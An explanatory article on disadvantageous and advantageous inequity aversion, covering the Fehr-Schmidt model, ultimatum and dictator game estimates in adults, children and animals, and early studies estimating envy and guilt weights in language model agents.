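# Disadvantageous and advantageous inequity aversion in language model agents

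## Two kinds of unfairness and the games that measure them

Economists and psychologists use the term inequity aversion for two reactions to an unequal split. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is a willingness to give something up to avoid ending with less than another party, and advantageous inequity aversion is a willingness to give something up to avoid ending with more. If two people share ten dollars and one gets eight, the person with two may dislike having less and be willing to lose the two dollars to stop the split. The person with eight may also dislike having more and hand some of the money over.

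When ten dollars is split eight to two, people usually resist getting the two dollars more strongly than getting the eight. In the last few years, researchers have asked whether the same holds for agents built on large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The answer matters to anyone who lets such an agent bargain, because an agent that dislikes getting less than the other party may reject a poor but still profitable deal, and one that dislikes getting more may give away its user's money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that people already use language models to negotiate for them, and that AI agents now settle economic trade-offs without direct human input. Most of the evidence comes from a few simple games that economists designed for people.

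Human adults rarely show one aversion without the other, so to examine each alone, Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2017) invented an alien species in *It's not fair*. In one version, the aliens reject a split of $2 for themselves and $8 for someone else, preferring that both get nothing, but accept $2 for themselves when the other gets $1. In another version, they accept the first split and reject the second. Either refusal costs an alien $2. In a simpler story, the aliens merely get upset over unequal pay, and 103 American participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the species really cares about fairness. The average rating was 5.32 for aliens who minded only being overpaid and 3.48 for aliens who minded only being underpaid. Across four experiments, participants attributed the dislike of having less to envy when it appeared alone.

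### One formula for both

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote the two aversions into a single utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a player wants them. Let x be the player's own payoff and y the other player's. Then

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) equals the gap when the player is behind and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The envy weight α is the utility a player loses for each dollar they are behind, and the guilt weight β is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. In the split of eight and two, the gap is six dollars, so the poorer player's utility is 2 − 6α and the richer player's is 8 − 6β. With an α of 0.75, the poorer player's utility is −2.5, which is worse than the zero they would have if both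 players got nothing. With a β of 0.3, the richer player loses only 1.8 to guilt and has a utility of 6.2.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that players compare their payoffs with an equal split. They defend this assumption for laboratory experiments, where strangers arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. They also assume that players care only about gaps between their own payoff and those of others, not about gaps among the others. With more than two players, the formula averages a player's gaps with everyone else in the group.

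"Envy" and "guilt" are nicknames for the two weights. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) builds the formula into the rewards of artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and describes the formula's two terms as "reductionist models" of those emotions. The names don't imply that the player feels anything. They may not be the best names for human motives either, since *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) argues for reading guilt as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

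Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so that a player minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. Their main evidence is a 1989 experiment in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank possible payoffs for themselves and a comparison person. People strongly preferred equal payoffs to earning less than the other person, while their dislike of earning more was weaker and less common. Fehr and Schmidt liken this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The limit on β remains an assumption about people, and Hughes and colleagues describe the later evidence for it as mixed. It may not hold for a language model, and a study that imposed it in advance could not detect a model whose β is larger than its α.

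They also keep β at or above 0 and below 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games in question. They set the upper limit because a player with a β of 1 would be willing to burn a dollar to reduce their lead, which they find very implausible. The player would lose the dollar, but reducing the lead by a dollar would be worth β, or one dollar, to them.

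Fehr and Schmidt set no such ceiling on α. A player who is behind can narrow the gap by spending a dollar to make the other player lose more than a dollar. The player will do so if the other's loss is at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 for an α of 1 and $1.25 for an α of 4. It is unusual for someone to spend a dollar to make another person lose only $1.25, but Fehr and Schmidt think the way some people bargain implies an α of 4.

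### The ultimatum game and the envy weight

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

A purely selfish player has an α and a β of zero. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of zero. A selfish proposer who knows this will offer nothing, or perhaps the smallest possible amount. Most human proposers, however, offer 40 to 50 percent, and human responders often reject low offers.

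Those refusals are what makes the game useful, because they have a price. Suppose that the sum is 1 and the responder's share is s, less than half. After a refusal both players have zero, so there is no gap and the responder's utility is zero. After an acceptance the proposer has 1 − s, the gap is 1 − 2s, and the responder's utility is s − α(1 − 2s). The responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest share that he or she will take, is the point at which these two utilities are equal. Setting s − α(1 − 2s) to zero gives

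α = s/(1 − 2s)

A responder whose threshold is 3 out of 10 gets 4 less than the proposer at that offer, so α is 3/4, or 0.75. Solving the same equation for the threshold gives s = α/(1 + 2α) for any envy weight α.

| Acceptance threshold (share of the sum) | Envy weight α |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 1 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 45% | 4.5 |

The weight α rises steeply as the threshold nears one half. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 percent adds about 0.2 to α, while raising it from 40 to 45 percent adds 2.5. An average of α over many players therefore depends heavily on the few who demand almost half.

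Experiments also have to use whole units of money, which makes the estimates coarser than the formula suggests. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked each responder to accept or reject all 21 whole-pound offers from a sum of £20 before learning the real one. They placed the threshold halfway between the highest offer refused and the lowest offer accepted. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, ran the game on language models with sums of $2 to $10 and used the lowest accepted offer itself. If a responder refuses $2 out of $10 and accepts $3, the halfway rule gives an α of 0.5 and the lowest-offer rule gives 0.75. With a sum of $2 the method fails, because the only whole-dollar offer between nothing and everything is the equal split.

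α is also hard to estimate at both ends of the scale. Someone who rejects every offer below half could have any large α, and Blanco and colleagues assigned such people 4.5. Someone who accepts even an offer of zero gets an α of 0, but might be glad to see the other person do well.

We can learn almost nothing about the guilt weight, β, from a responder's choices, because a responder within the Fehr–Schmidt limits accepts every offer of half or more. If the proposer offers eight dollars out of ten, for example, the responder is ahead by six and can remove that lead only by refusing, which destroys all ten dollars. Refusing would take a β above 1.33, which is outside the model's limits. The aliens who turned down $2 because the other would get only $1 would need a β above 2.

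A large offer doesn't reliably show that a proposer is generous, because the proposer may only be trying to avoid refusal. A proposer with a β above 0.5 offers half, whoever the responder is. One with a lower β offers as little as the responder seems likely to accept, which can also be half if responders seem demanding enough. Blanco and colleagues found that their participants' thresholds were so high that even a selfish proposer would have done best to offer an equal split.

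### Dictator games and the guilt weight

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum and the other cannot change the result, so the dictator has no reason to fear refusal. A purely selfish dictator keeps everything.

For a dictator who dislikes being ahead, each dollar given away costs one dollar and shortens the lead by two, because one player goes down by a dollar while the other goes up by a dollar. The gift is therefore worth 2β − 1 per dollar. In the notation used above, a dictator who gives a share s of up to one half has utility

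U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

If β exceeds 0.5, each dollar given raises the dictator's utility until the shares are equal. The dictator stops there because giving more would reduce their own payoff and leave them with less than the recipient. If β is below 0.5, every dollar given lowers utility, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between giving nothing, giving half, and giving any amount in between.

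The formula thus predicts gifts of half or nothing, but people do not behave this way. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and the other 60 percent gave something in between. They suggest assuming that each further dollar of lead bothers the dictator more than the one before, so that a dictator gives only until the lead is small enough to tolerate. Most researchers still estimate the linear version, although *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) treats its half-or-nothing prediction as a reason to avoid linear utility. Under the linear version, a gift in the ordinary dictator game shows only whether β is above or below 0.5, so it cannot distinguish a β of 0.1 from a β of 0.4.

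Blanco and colleagues changed the game to get a finer reading. Their dictator makes 21 choices, each between two pairs of payoffs. One pair is always (20, 0), with £20 for the dictator and nothing for the other player. The alternative is an equal pair (x, x), where x runs from 0 to 20 in steps of one pound. The dictator's utility from (20, 0) is 20 − 20β. The equal pair has no gap, so its utility is just x. A dictator who finds the two equally good has 20 − 20β = x, and therefore

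β = 1 − x/20

A dictator who is indifferent at x = 14 has a β of 0.3 and will give up £6 to remove a lead of £20, or 30 pence per pound of lead. A dictator who is indifferent at x = 10 has a β of 0.5, and one who is indifferent at x = 2 has a β of 0.9.

Most players choose (20, 0) while x is low and switch to the equal pair as x rises. As with the responders, Blanco and colleagues put the point of indifference halfway between the last choice before the switch and the first one after it. A dictator who prefers (0, 0) to (20, 0) gets a β of 1, and one who prefers (20, 0) even to (20, 20) gets a β of 0, though the true weights may lie outside that range. Choosing (14, 14) over (20, 0) also raises the total from £20 to £28, so a dictator who merely likes larger totals would do it too. The same people played both games, and 23 of the 61 had a β larger than their α.

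The formula for β was made for this menu of choices and can give misleading values when researchers use it elsewhere. Ross and colleagues calculated β as one minus the share that a model offered in the ultimatum game. Llama 2 13B offered 56 percent on average, which gives it a guilt weight of 0.44, while GPT-4 offered 46 percent, which gives it 0.54. The more generous proposer thus gets the lower guilt weight, and a proposer who offered nothing would get the highest possible β. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also takes β from average ultimatum offers, but in that paper a larger β means larger offers. Guilt weights from the two studies are not on the same scale as each other or as those of Blanco and colleagues.

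### How a language model plays

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by adding one token after another. An LLM agent is an LLM whose output other software turns into actions. If the model writes "accept", the software records an acceptance, sends a payment or signs an order.

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind that raters prefer. They can also train it toward a narrower target. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model toward preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then closely matched those levels. Developers increasingly rely on post-training to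 improve performance, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review. A preference for equal splits could come from the human writing in the initial data, the raters, or a developer's decision about how an assistant should behave.

Researchers have a model play a game by describing it in a prompt, the text the model receives. Ross and colleagues put the rules and a required answer format in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the particular turn in the user prompt. For instance, they tell a responder that the other player has ten dollars and offers three. The responder must then calculate both payoffs, state a decision and give a reason. The researchers analyzed only models that got the payoffs right in more than 80 percent of their replies, reasoning that a model that cannot calculate the payoffs cannot show envy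 or guilt about them. No money changes hands, even when the prompt mentions it. For example, the responder prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a division of 100 tokens "which have real monetary value".

The researcher can also give the model a persona. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares agents given only an identity number with agents given a fairness-minded persona. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) deals with models that make ultimatum and dictator game decisions on a person's behalf, so the x in the formula is that person's money.

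The same model may give different answers to the same question because it chooses each token by a random draw. Before each draw, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the rule Buchanan and Foster set out, a token with score u has a probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. If "accept" and "reject" are the only possible tokens and "accept" scores one point higher, the model accepts 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. The rate approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. Ross and colleagues saw no variation when they repeated their prompts at a temperature of zero.

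Researchers therefore repeat each prompt many times and count the answers. Ross and colleagues and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* both used 100 repetitions at a temperature of 1, and both define a model's acceptance threshold as the lowest offer it accepts more than half the time. A model's answers vary for a different reason than answers in a human experiment do. If 70 of 100 people accept an offer, the other 30 are different people with different tastes, whereas a model that accepts 70 times out of 100 has given both answers to the same question. Changing the temperature would alter that count without changing the model's underlying scores.

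When researchers can inspect a model's inner workings, they can read its probabilities directly instead of sampling repeatedly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this for the dictator game with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid gifts, and averaged the gifts, weighted by probability. With a neutral prompt, the average gift was 46.4 percent of the money. It was 49.1 percent when the prompt described the model as a generous decision maker, and 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous". Buchanan and Foster relied on repeated sampling for closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities.

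Details that don't affect the payoffs can still change a model's answers. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports how recent open models chose between two lettered options in a guessing game. When Gemma 4 31B had to answer at once, it picked the first-listed letter 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for Qwen3.8 27B. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did not favor the first option, but it favored some letters over others. An acceptance rate, and any α that a researcher calculates from it, therefore applies only to the model and wording tested. Ross and colleagues checked their ultimatum results by changing the answer format, and of the models they tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo made significantly different offers.

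## How adults, children and other animals treat each kind

We need to know how strong the asymmetry between the two aversions is in people before we can say that a language model shares or reverses it. Economists have estimated the envy weight α and the guilt weight β many times since 1999, and the gap between them is smaller and less reliable than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The asymmetry is clearer in children, who refuse to get less than a peer years before they refuse to get more. Researchers still disagree about whether other animals have either aversion.

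### Adults

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles, converting those with the opposite sign to Fehr and Schmidt's convention. Their method counts precise estimates more heavily and allows for similarity between estimates from the same study. The average α, the weight on disadvantageous inequity, was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β, the weight on advantageous inequity, was 0.331, with a 95 percent range of 0.266 to 0.396.

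A responder with an α of 0.467 refuses any offer below about 24 percent of the sum. A dictator with a β of 0.331 gives nothing in the ordinary dictator game, but would give up about £6.60 to remove a £20 lead over the other player in Blanco and colleagues' menu of choices.

The average α is larger than the average β, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but the two ranges overlap, and Nunnari and Pozzi could not conclude that α is larger. Pooling the same estimates more simply gives 0.300 for α and 0.282 for β. Researchers estimated both weights together in 140 cases, and α was larger than β in only 57 of them.

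Even if α were clearly larger than β, it would not follow that people pay more to reduce a disadvantage than to reduce a lead. When a player who is ahead gives money to the other, both the giver's loss and the other's gain narrow the gap, but when a player who is behind pays to lower the other's payoff, the payment offsets part of the reduction in the gap. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player who is ahead will pay up to β/(1 − β) dollars to raise the other's payoff by a dollar, which is $0.49 at the average β. A player who is behind will pay up to α/(1 + α) dollars to lower the other's payoff by a dollar, which is $0.32 at the average α. Nunnari and Pozzi give $0.87 for the second figure, but they calculate it as α/(1 − α), which does not follow from the formula.

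The type of task affects the estimates more than any other feature examined. In a strategic game, such as the ultimatum game, a player's earnings depend partly on what someone else does, whereas in an individual choice, such as the dictator game, one person decides the payoffs for both. In strategic games, estimates of α (aversion to having less than others) are far higher than estimates of β (aversion to having more), but in individual choices they are lower.

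| Pooled estimates | Envy weight α | Guilt weight β |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| All tasks, corrected for possible publication bias | 0.34 | 0.40 |

So the familiar human pattern appears mainly when there is somebody to blame. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 may dislike the gap or may want to punish the proposer for creating it, and the refusal looks the same either way. Nunnari and Pozzi take the difference between tasks as support for the view that α, when estimated from games, measures both motives. For β, they suggest that people are less comfortable being ahead when it is entirely their own doing, perhaps because they care how they look.

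Correcting for publication bias also reverses the order of the two averages. If journals preferred certain results, imprecise estimates in the opposite direction would be missing from the literature, and imprecise estimates of a negative α and of a large positive β are scarce. Nunnari and Pozzi don't find this compelling evidence of publication bias, because the games rule out some values. For instance, the method of Blanco and colleagues cannot produce an α below 0 or a β above 1.

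People also differ a great deal. To match the results of early ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0 and 10 percent have an α of 4. A later study by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, which Nunnari and Pozzi include, sorted its participants into three types, and an average across them describes almost nobody in the group. About 12 percent had an α of 0.44, while the other 88 percent had an α slightly below zero, meaning they were mildly pleased to see the other person do well even when they were behind.

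Across the 140 pairs of estimates, the correlation between α and β was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Several earlier studies that measured both weights in the same people also found no clear link. Someone who resents being behind is no more likely than anyone else to feel bad about being ahead, which makes it hard to see the two aversions as a single taste for equality that is stronger on one side.

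Most of these participants were college students in Europe and the United States. Among them, β was about 0.2 higher in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, taken together, than in northern Europe or the United States. The studies also differ in other ways, so nationality may not be the cause.

### Children

Games for adults usually test reactions to only one kind of inequality, and the task often differs between the two kinds. The Inequity Game tests both with the same kind of task. Blake and McAuliffe introduced it in 2011, and *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure in detail.

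Two children who don't know each other sit face to face across an apparatus with a tray on each side. Only one of them, the decider, can reach its two handles. An experimenter puts candies on the other child's tray first, so that the decider notices them, and then on the decider's own. If the decider pulls the green handle, the trays tip outward and each child gets the candies on their own tray. If the decider pulls the red handle, the trays tip inward and all the candies fall into a middle bowl, so neither child gets any. The children practice with small amounts first, and a decider who never tries the red handle then gets an extra practice turn with it.

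In the 2013 version, some deciders faced an offer of one candy for themselves and four for the peer, and others faced the reverse. Both groups also faced equal splits of one candy each, which showed how often children pulled the red handle for reasons unrelated to inequality.

Children begin to refuse the smaller share at around four and the larger share at around eight, though some experiments have found children as young as three refusing the smaller share. McAuliffe and colleagues take the roughly four-year gap between the two refusals as a sign that different mechanisms produce them.

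However, a decider who refuses one candy against the partner's four gives up only one candy, which under the Fehr–Schmidt formula requires an α above 1/3. Refusing four against one means giving up four candies and requires a β above 4/3. A six-year-old who accepts the four candies may therefore dislike being ahead, but not enough to give up four candies. The eight-year-olds who refuse are giving up more than the model allows.

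A child who pulls the red handle might also be complaining to the adult to get a better offer next time. To check this, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 124 pairs of children aged four to nine in parks around Boston. The experimenter chose the split in half the rounds, and a randomly drawn card determined it in the other half. Deciders first had to show they understood that the experimenter didn't control the cards. Children refused unequal splits equally often in both cases, so they don't seem to have been bargaining with the experimenter.

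In a second experiment, the decider saw one candy on the near side and four on the far side, but no other child was there to receive the four. Children still often refused the single candy, though less often than when another child would get the four. Part of what looks like envy in this game is therefore a reaction to a small reward beside a large one. Adults similarly refused many low ultimatum offers from a computer in an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, though they refused more when the same offers came from a person.

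Refusals of the larger share almost disappeared when there was no peer. A child with four candies on the near side and one on the far side has no reason to be disappointed, and without a peer, the child is not ahead of anyone. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that the aversion to being ahead is genuinely social. This aversion is rarer than the aversion to being behind, but it is clearer evidence of a concern for fairness.

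### Culture and learning

Refusing the larger share is also less widespread. Blake and colleagues later took the Inequity Game to seven countries. Children in all of them refused to get less than a peer, but Wikipedia's *Inequity aversion in animals* (2019) reports that older children refused to get more in only three. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that children as young as four give something up to avoid a disadvantage in every culture studied so far. Because older children refused the larger share in only some countries, that aversion seems to depend on local teaching or example as well as age.

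Adults can learn advantageous inequity aversion from an example in a single session. In one experiment, 200 adults first played as responders in the ultimatum game, with offers from 10 to 90 percent of the money. They often refused low offers and rarely high ones. They then made the same decisions for another person, known as the Teacher, without gaining or losing anything themselves. After each decision, they learned whether the Teacher would have preferred to accept or refuse. The Teacher objected only to getting less than the proposer for half the participants, and to any unequal split for the other half. Finally, everyone played for themselves again.

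Participants whose Teacher had objected to every unequal split became more willing to turn down offers that put them ahead. Their refusals rose by about 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 percent, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 percent. They also came to rate such offers as less fair. Their response to low offers, which put them behind, changed no differently from the other group's.

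The participants could have learned by rote to refuse the 90 percent offer and accept the equal one. The researchers compared that explanation with one in which participants estimate the Teacher's envy and guilt, using two weights like those in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, and update their estimate after each piece of feedback. The second explanation fitted the choices better. People apparently inferred a preference from the feedback and adopted part of it, even though it cost them money. The change was modest, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

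### Monkeys, grapes and cucumbers

If the aversion to being behind appears early and in every culture studied, it may be older than our species. In 2003 Brosnan and de Waal published the first test of this in another animal, the capuchin monkey. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Two monkeys sat side by side, and each in turn received a small rock that it could hand back to the experimenter for food. In the baseline condition, both got a piece of cucumber. In the inequity condition, the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, while the subject still got cucumber. In a third condition, the partner got the grape without handing anything back. In a fourth, there was no partner, and the experimenter put the grape into the empty space next door.

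The monkeys more often refused to hand over the rock or accept the food when the partner got a grape. They also refused more often when the grape went into the empty space, even though no other monkey was better off. Critics have raised this point ever since.

The test also differs from the human games in what a refusal does to the partner. A child who pulls the red handle makes the other child lose the candies too, but when a monkey refuses its cucumber, the partner keeps the grape. If the cucumber is worth c and the grape g, accepting gives the monkey a utility of c − α(g − c), while refusing gives it −αg. Accepting is better by (1 + α)c, so a monkey that followed the Fehr–Schmidt formula would always take the cucumber, and a more envious monkey (one with a higher α) would have more reason to take it. Refusing widens the gap, so it may be a protest but can't be an attempt to reduce the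 gap. Economists call the human version of this test the impunity game, and Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019) point out in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* that people often turn down unfair offers in it as well.

Researchers have since reported similar refusals in chimpanzees, macaques, dogs, wolves, crows and other animals, though some studies of several of these species found none. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed the capuchin research and concluded that the evidence is mixed, and that experiments are more likely to find an effect when the monkeys have to work for the food. Brosnan has proposed that the aversion evolved in species whose members cooperate with non-relatives, which would explain why orangutans, which are mostly solitary, don't show it.

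The kea, a New Zealand parrot, provides a test of that idea because it lives in complex groups but doesn't appear to cooperate in the wild. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, trained four young males to exchange wooden tokens for peanut or a pet food they preferred. The birds kept exchanging when a partner got the better food or got peanut for free. They exchanged less when they got nothing, whether or not a partner was there to get something. The result fits Brosnan's proposal, but four birds are too few to confirm it, and the proposal doesn't easily explain the failures to find inequity aversion in capuchins and chimpanzees, which do cooperate.

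There is less evidence that animals mind getting more than a partner. In 2013, McAuliffe and colleagues knew of no direct test in any species. They knew of one indirect test, from 2010, in which Brosnan and colleagues reported that chimpanzees sometimes refused a reward better than their partner's. Oberliessen and Kalenscher later listed positive results from capuchins and rats, negative results from dogs, and both from macaques and chimpanzees. Most of these experiments let the animal choose between two ways of distributing food between itself and a partner. If both options give the chooser the same amount, picking the one that also feeds the partner shows some regard for the partner, but doesn't show that the chooser would give anything up.

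### Envy or disappointment

The main rival explanation for the refusals is disappointment. A monkey that has just seen a grape may find cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. Another version is that the animal is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better. Engelmann and colleagues tested this second version on chimpanzees by having either a person or a machine hand out the food, with or without a partner present. The chimpanzees refused food more often when a person handed it out, and the partner's presence made no difference.

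Oberliessen and Kalenscher doubt that this rules out inequity aversion. To be disappointed in the experimenter, an animal has to understand that the experimenter could have done better. They consider this cognitively demanding, and think an animal capable of it may well feel unfairly treated. They also argue that if seeing a partner's grape makes a monkey expect one too, the monkey is already comparing itself with the partner. Ritov and colleagues think this comparison is more demanding than disappointment in the experimenter, because an animal that objects to a partner's better treatment has to track what both of them get, measure the difference against some standard such as equality, and recognize that the experimenter could have treated both alike.

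To decide between the explanations, Ritov and colleagues asked other researchers for their original data. They received data from 23 of the 30 eligible studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They then fitted three statistical models.

In the first model, the odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got a better deal as in all other trials, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.97 to 1.72, so the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers also found no significant effect when they looked only at chimpanzees, only at capuchins, or only at species that earlier studies had reported to be inequity averse. In the second model, animals refused more when someone handled or ate a better food in front of them, regardless of who got it. This effect was significant, with an increase by a factor of about 1.7.

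The third model tested the two explanations against each other. It used only trials in which a better food was visible, to test whether it mattered that a partner received it. The estimated factor was 1.00, which corresponds to no effect, but the interval, from 0.68 to 1.41, is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. Ritov and colleagues had planned the first model before they collected the data, while the second and third were exploratory.

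Their conclusion covers only experiments in which an animal accepts or refuses a reward, so it leaves out all the studies of dogs, which usually measure how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up and have often found an effect. Pooling many species could also hide a real aversion in one of them. Missing data is a smaller worry, since only one of the seven studies they could not obtain had reported a positive result.

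Bonobos may be such a species. Five months after the meta-analysis came out, Radovanović and colleagues published a token-exchange test of six bonobos, with both foods visible throughout. They combined the results with data from an earlier experiment by Bräuer and colleagues, which Ritov and colleagues had listed as finding no inequity aversion in bonobos. In the combined data, the odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times as high when the partner got the same food as when the partner got better food. However, the bonobos refused in only 57 of the 1,138 trials in the new experiment.

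The same bonobos then took the test with the person and the machine. When the machine handed out the food, they refused far more often if a partner was there to get the better share, which inequity aversion predicts but disappointment doesn't. When a person handed it out, the partner's presence didn't increase refusals, although a person had also handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this, and only three bonobos faced the machine. The result leaves open whether bonobos are averse to inequity, but it doesn't overturn the broader finding. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, had argued before the meta-analysis that some other species do care about inequality, and the bonobo results give that view some new support.

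People show disappointment too, as the children who refused a single candy in an empty room did. But Ritov and colleagues note that human studies with equivalent procedures have found a social effect that remains after researchers subtract the effect of disappointment.

### Why the two aversions might differ

The most common explanation for disadvantageous inequity aversion is that it protects against exploitation. Someone who does half the work and accepts a tenth of the proceeds invites the same treatment next time. Radovanović and colleagues describe how a refusal can help later, both by punishing the unfair partner and by letting the disadvantaged one look for a better partner. The benefit goes directly to the one who refuses, which may be why the aversion appears so early and so widely.

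Minding an advantage has a less direct benefit, because turning down the larger share means giving up more at the time and helps only if others notice and respond. Radovanović and colleagues suggest that refusing shows future partners that one cooperates fairly and discourages them from treating one unfairly in return. A child has to understand reputation, or at least the local rules about sharing, before this makes sense, which fits the later age at which this aversion appears and the differences between countries. Reputation and norms are hard to separate as explanations, because a good reputation usually comes from following the norms.

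Oberliessen and Kalenscher discuss a third explanation, proposed by Chen and Santos, that does not rely on a concern for fairness. On this account, an animal treats its partner's reward as a reference point and experiences anything below it as a loss. Because of loss aversion, being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases, and being ahead may bring no pleasure at all. This explains the asymmetry between the two kinds of aversion, but not why anyone would refuse the larger share.

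These explanations concern people and animals, but each also implies something about an agent that learned from human text. A language model has no history of exploitation to guard against. If it refuses low offers, it most likely learned to do so from the many descriptions of people who resent them, and in that case its refusals should closely follow the human pattern. Its α should be high when another player chose the split and much lower when the split was random or when the model picks between two pairs of payoffs. A model with the same α in all these cases would have learned something other than the human motive.

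If models reject small offers out of disappointment, the other player should hardly matter. A prompt that mentions a larger sum should make a model less willing to accept a small one, even if nobody receives the larger sum. Researchers could test this with a version of the empty-cage control from animal studies, in which the better food is placed in a cage with no animal in it. The prompt would mention eight dollars that the model will not get, without mentioning anyone who receives them.

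The reputation account suggests that language models would show the reverse of the usual human asymmetry. People in anonymous experiments can keep the money without being seen, but human raters often judge a model's answers during post-training. If raters, like Shaw and Choshen-Hillel's participants, see a dislike of having more as fairness and a dislike of having less as envy, post-training should give a model a higher β and a lower α than the people whose writing it learned from.

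If norms explain the aversion to being ahead, a model's β should also be less stable than its α. β should change with the language of the prompt, the persona and the examples the model has seen, just as the refusal of a larger share varies between countries. The experiment with the Teacher suggests that feedback could raise β without changing α, at least if a model learns from feedback as those adults did.

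## The case that language models reverse the human pattern

Several research teams report that language models share readily and seldom object to a bad deal, as one would expect if post-training rewards generosity. They estimate that the guilt weight β is larger than the envy weight α, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people.

In most of the paired human estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected, α was not the larger weight either, so the order alone does little to show that models differ from people. To show a difference, researchers have to find a higher β or a lower α than people have on the same measure. There is good evidence of a higher β for one model, GPT-4o, but the evidence for a lower α is mixed.

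### The first estimates

In 2024, Ross and colleagues gave the ultimatum game to nine models, all since replaced by newer ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, Claude 2.1 from Anthropic, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Six calculated the payoffs reliably enough to pass a competence test. Mistral 7B and the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2 failed it.

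In the caption to their estimates, they report 56 game settings, each sampled 100 times, but they report the same number for a separate gambling game. The correct number for the ultimatum game is probably 10, as listed in their appendix.

Most of the models accepted lower offers than people usually do and therefore got a lower α. Ross and colleagues write in their introduction and the caption that the models showed more guilt (β) than humans, but in their discussion of the results they write that it "generally follows human behavior".

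The higher figure is hard to trust because of the formula used to calculate it, which defines β as one minus the share offered. This gives values from 0.54 for GPT-4 down to 0.38 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62 percent on average. Those values are above the usual human estimates of 0.2 to 0.3, but the human estimates came from other methods. The same formula would give most human proposers a β of 0.5 to 0.6, so on this measure the models show no more guilt than people do.

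Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, and Ross and colleagues left its α off their chart because it was extremely large. A very large α can explain why a responder refuses everything below half, but not why it would refuse an equal split, which involves no inequality. As a proposer, the model gave away more than half. It passed the test of calculating payoffs, yet no pair of Fehr–Schmidt weights describes its choices. The researchers also could not rule out that some models were repeating answers from published accounts of the game, which is among the best known in economics.

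*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* followed much the same procedure with Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. Its α was 0.454, partly because offers had to be whole numbers, and its β was 0.542. The paper compares these with typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, and concludes that LLMs reverse the human order. But Gemma was the only model that played this game, since the paper's other model, Qwen, played a gambling game with no second player.

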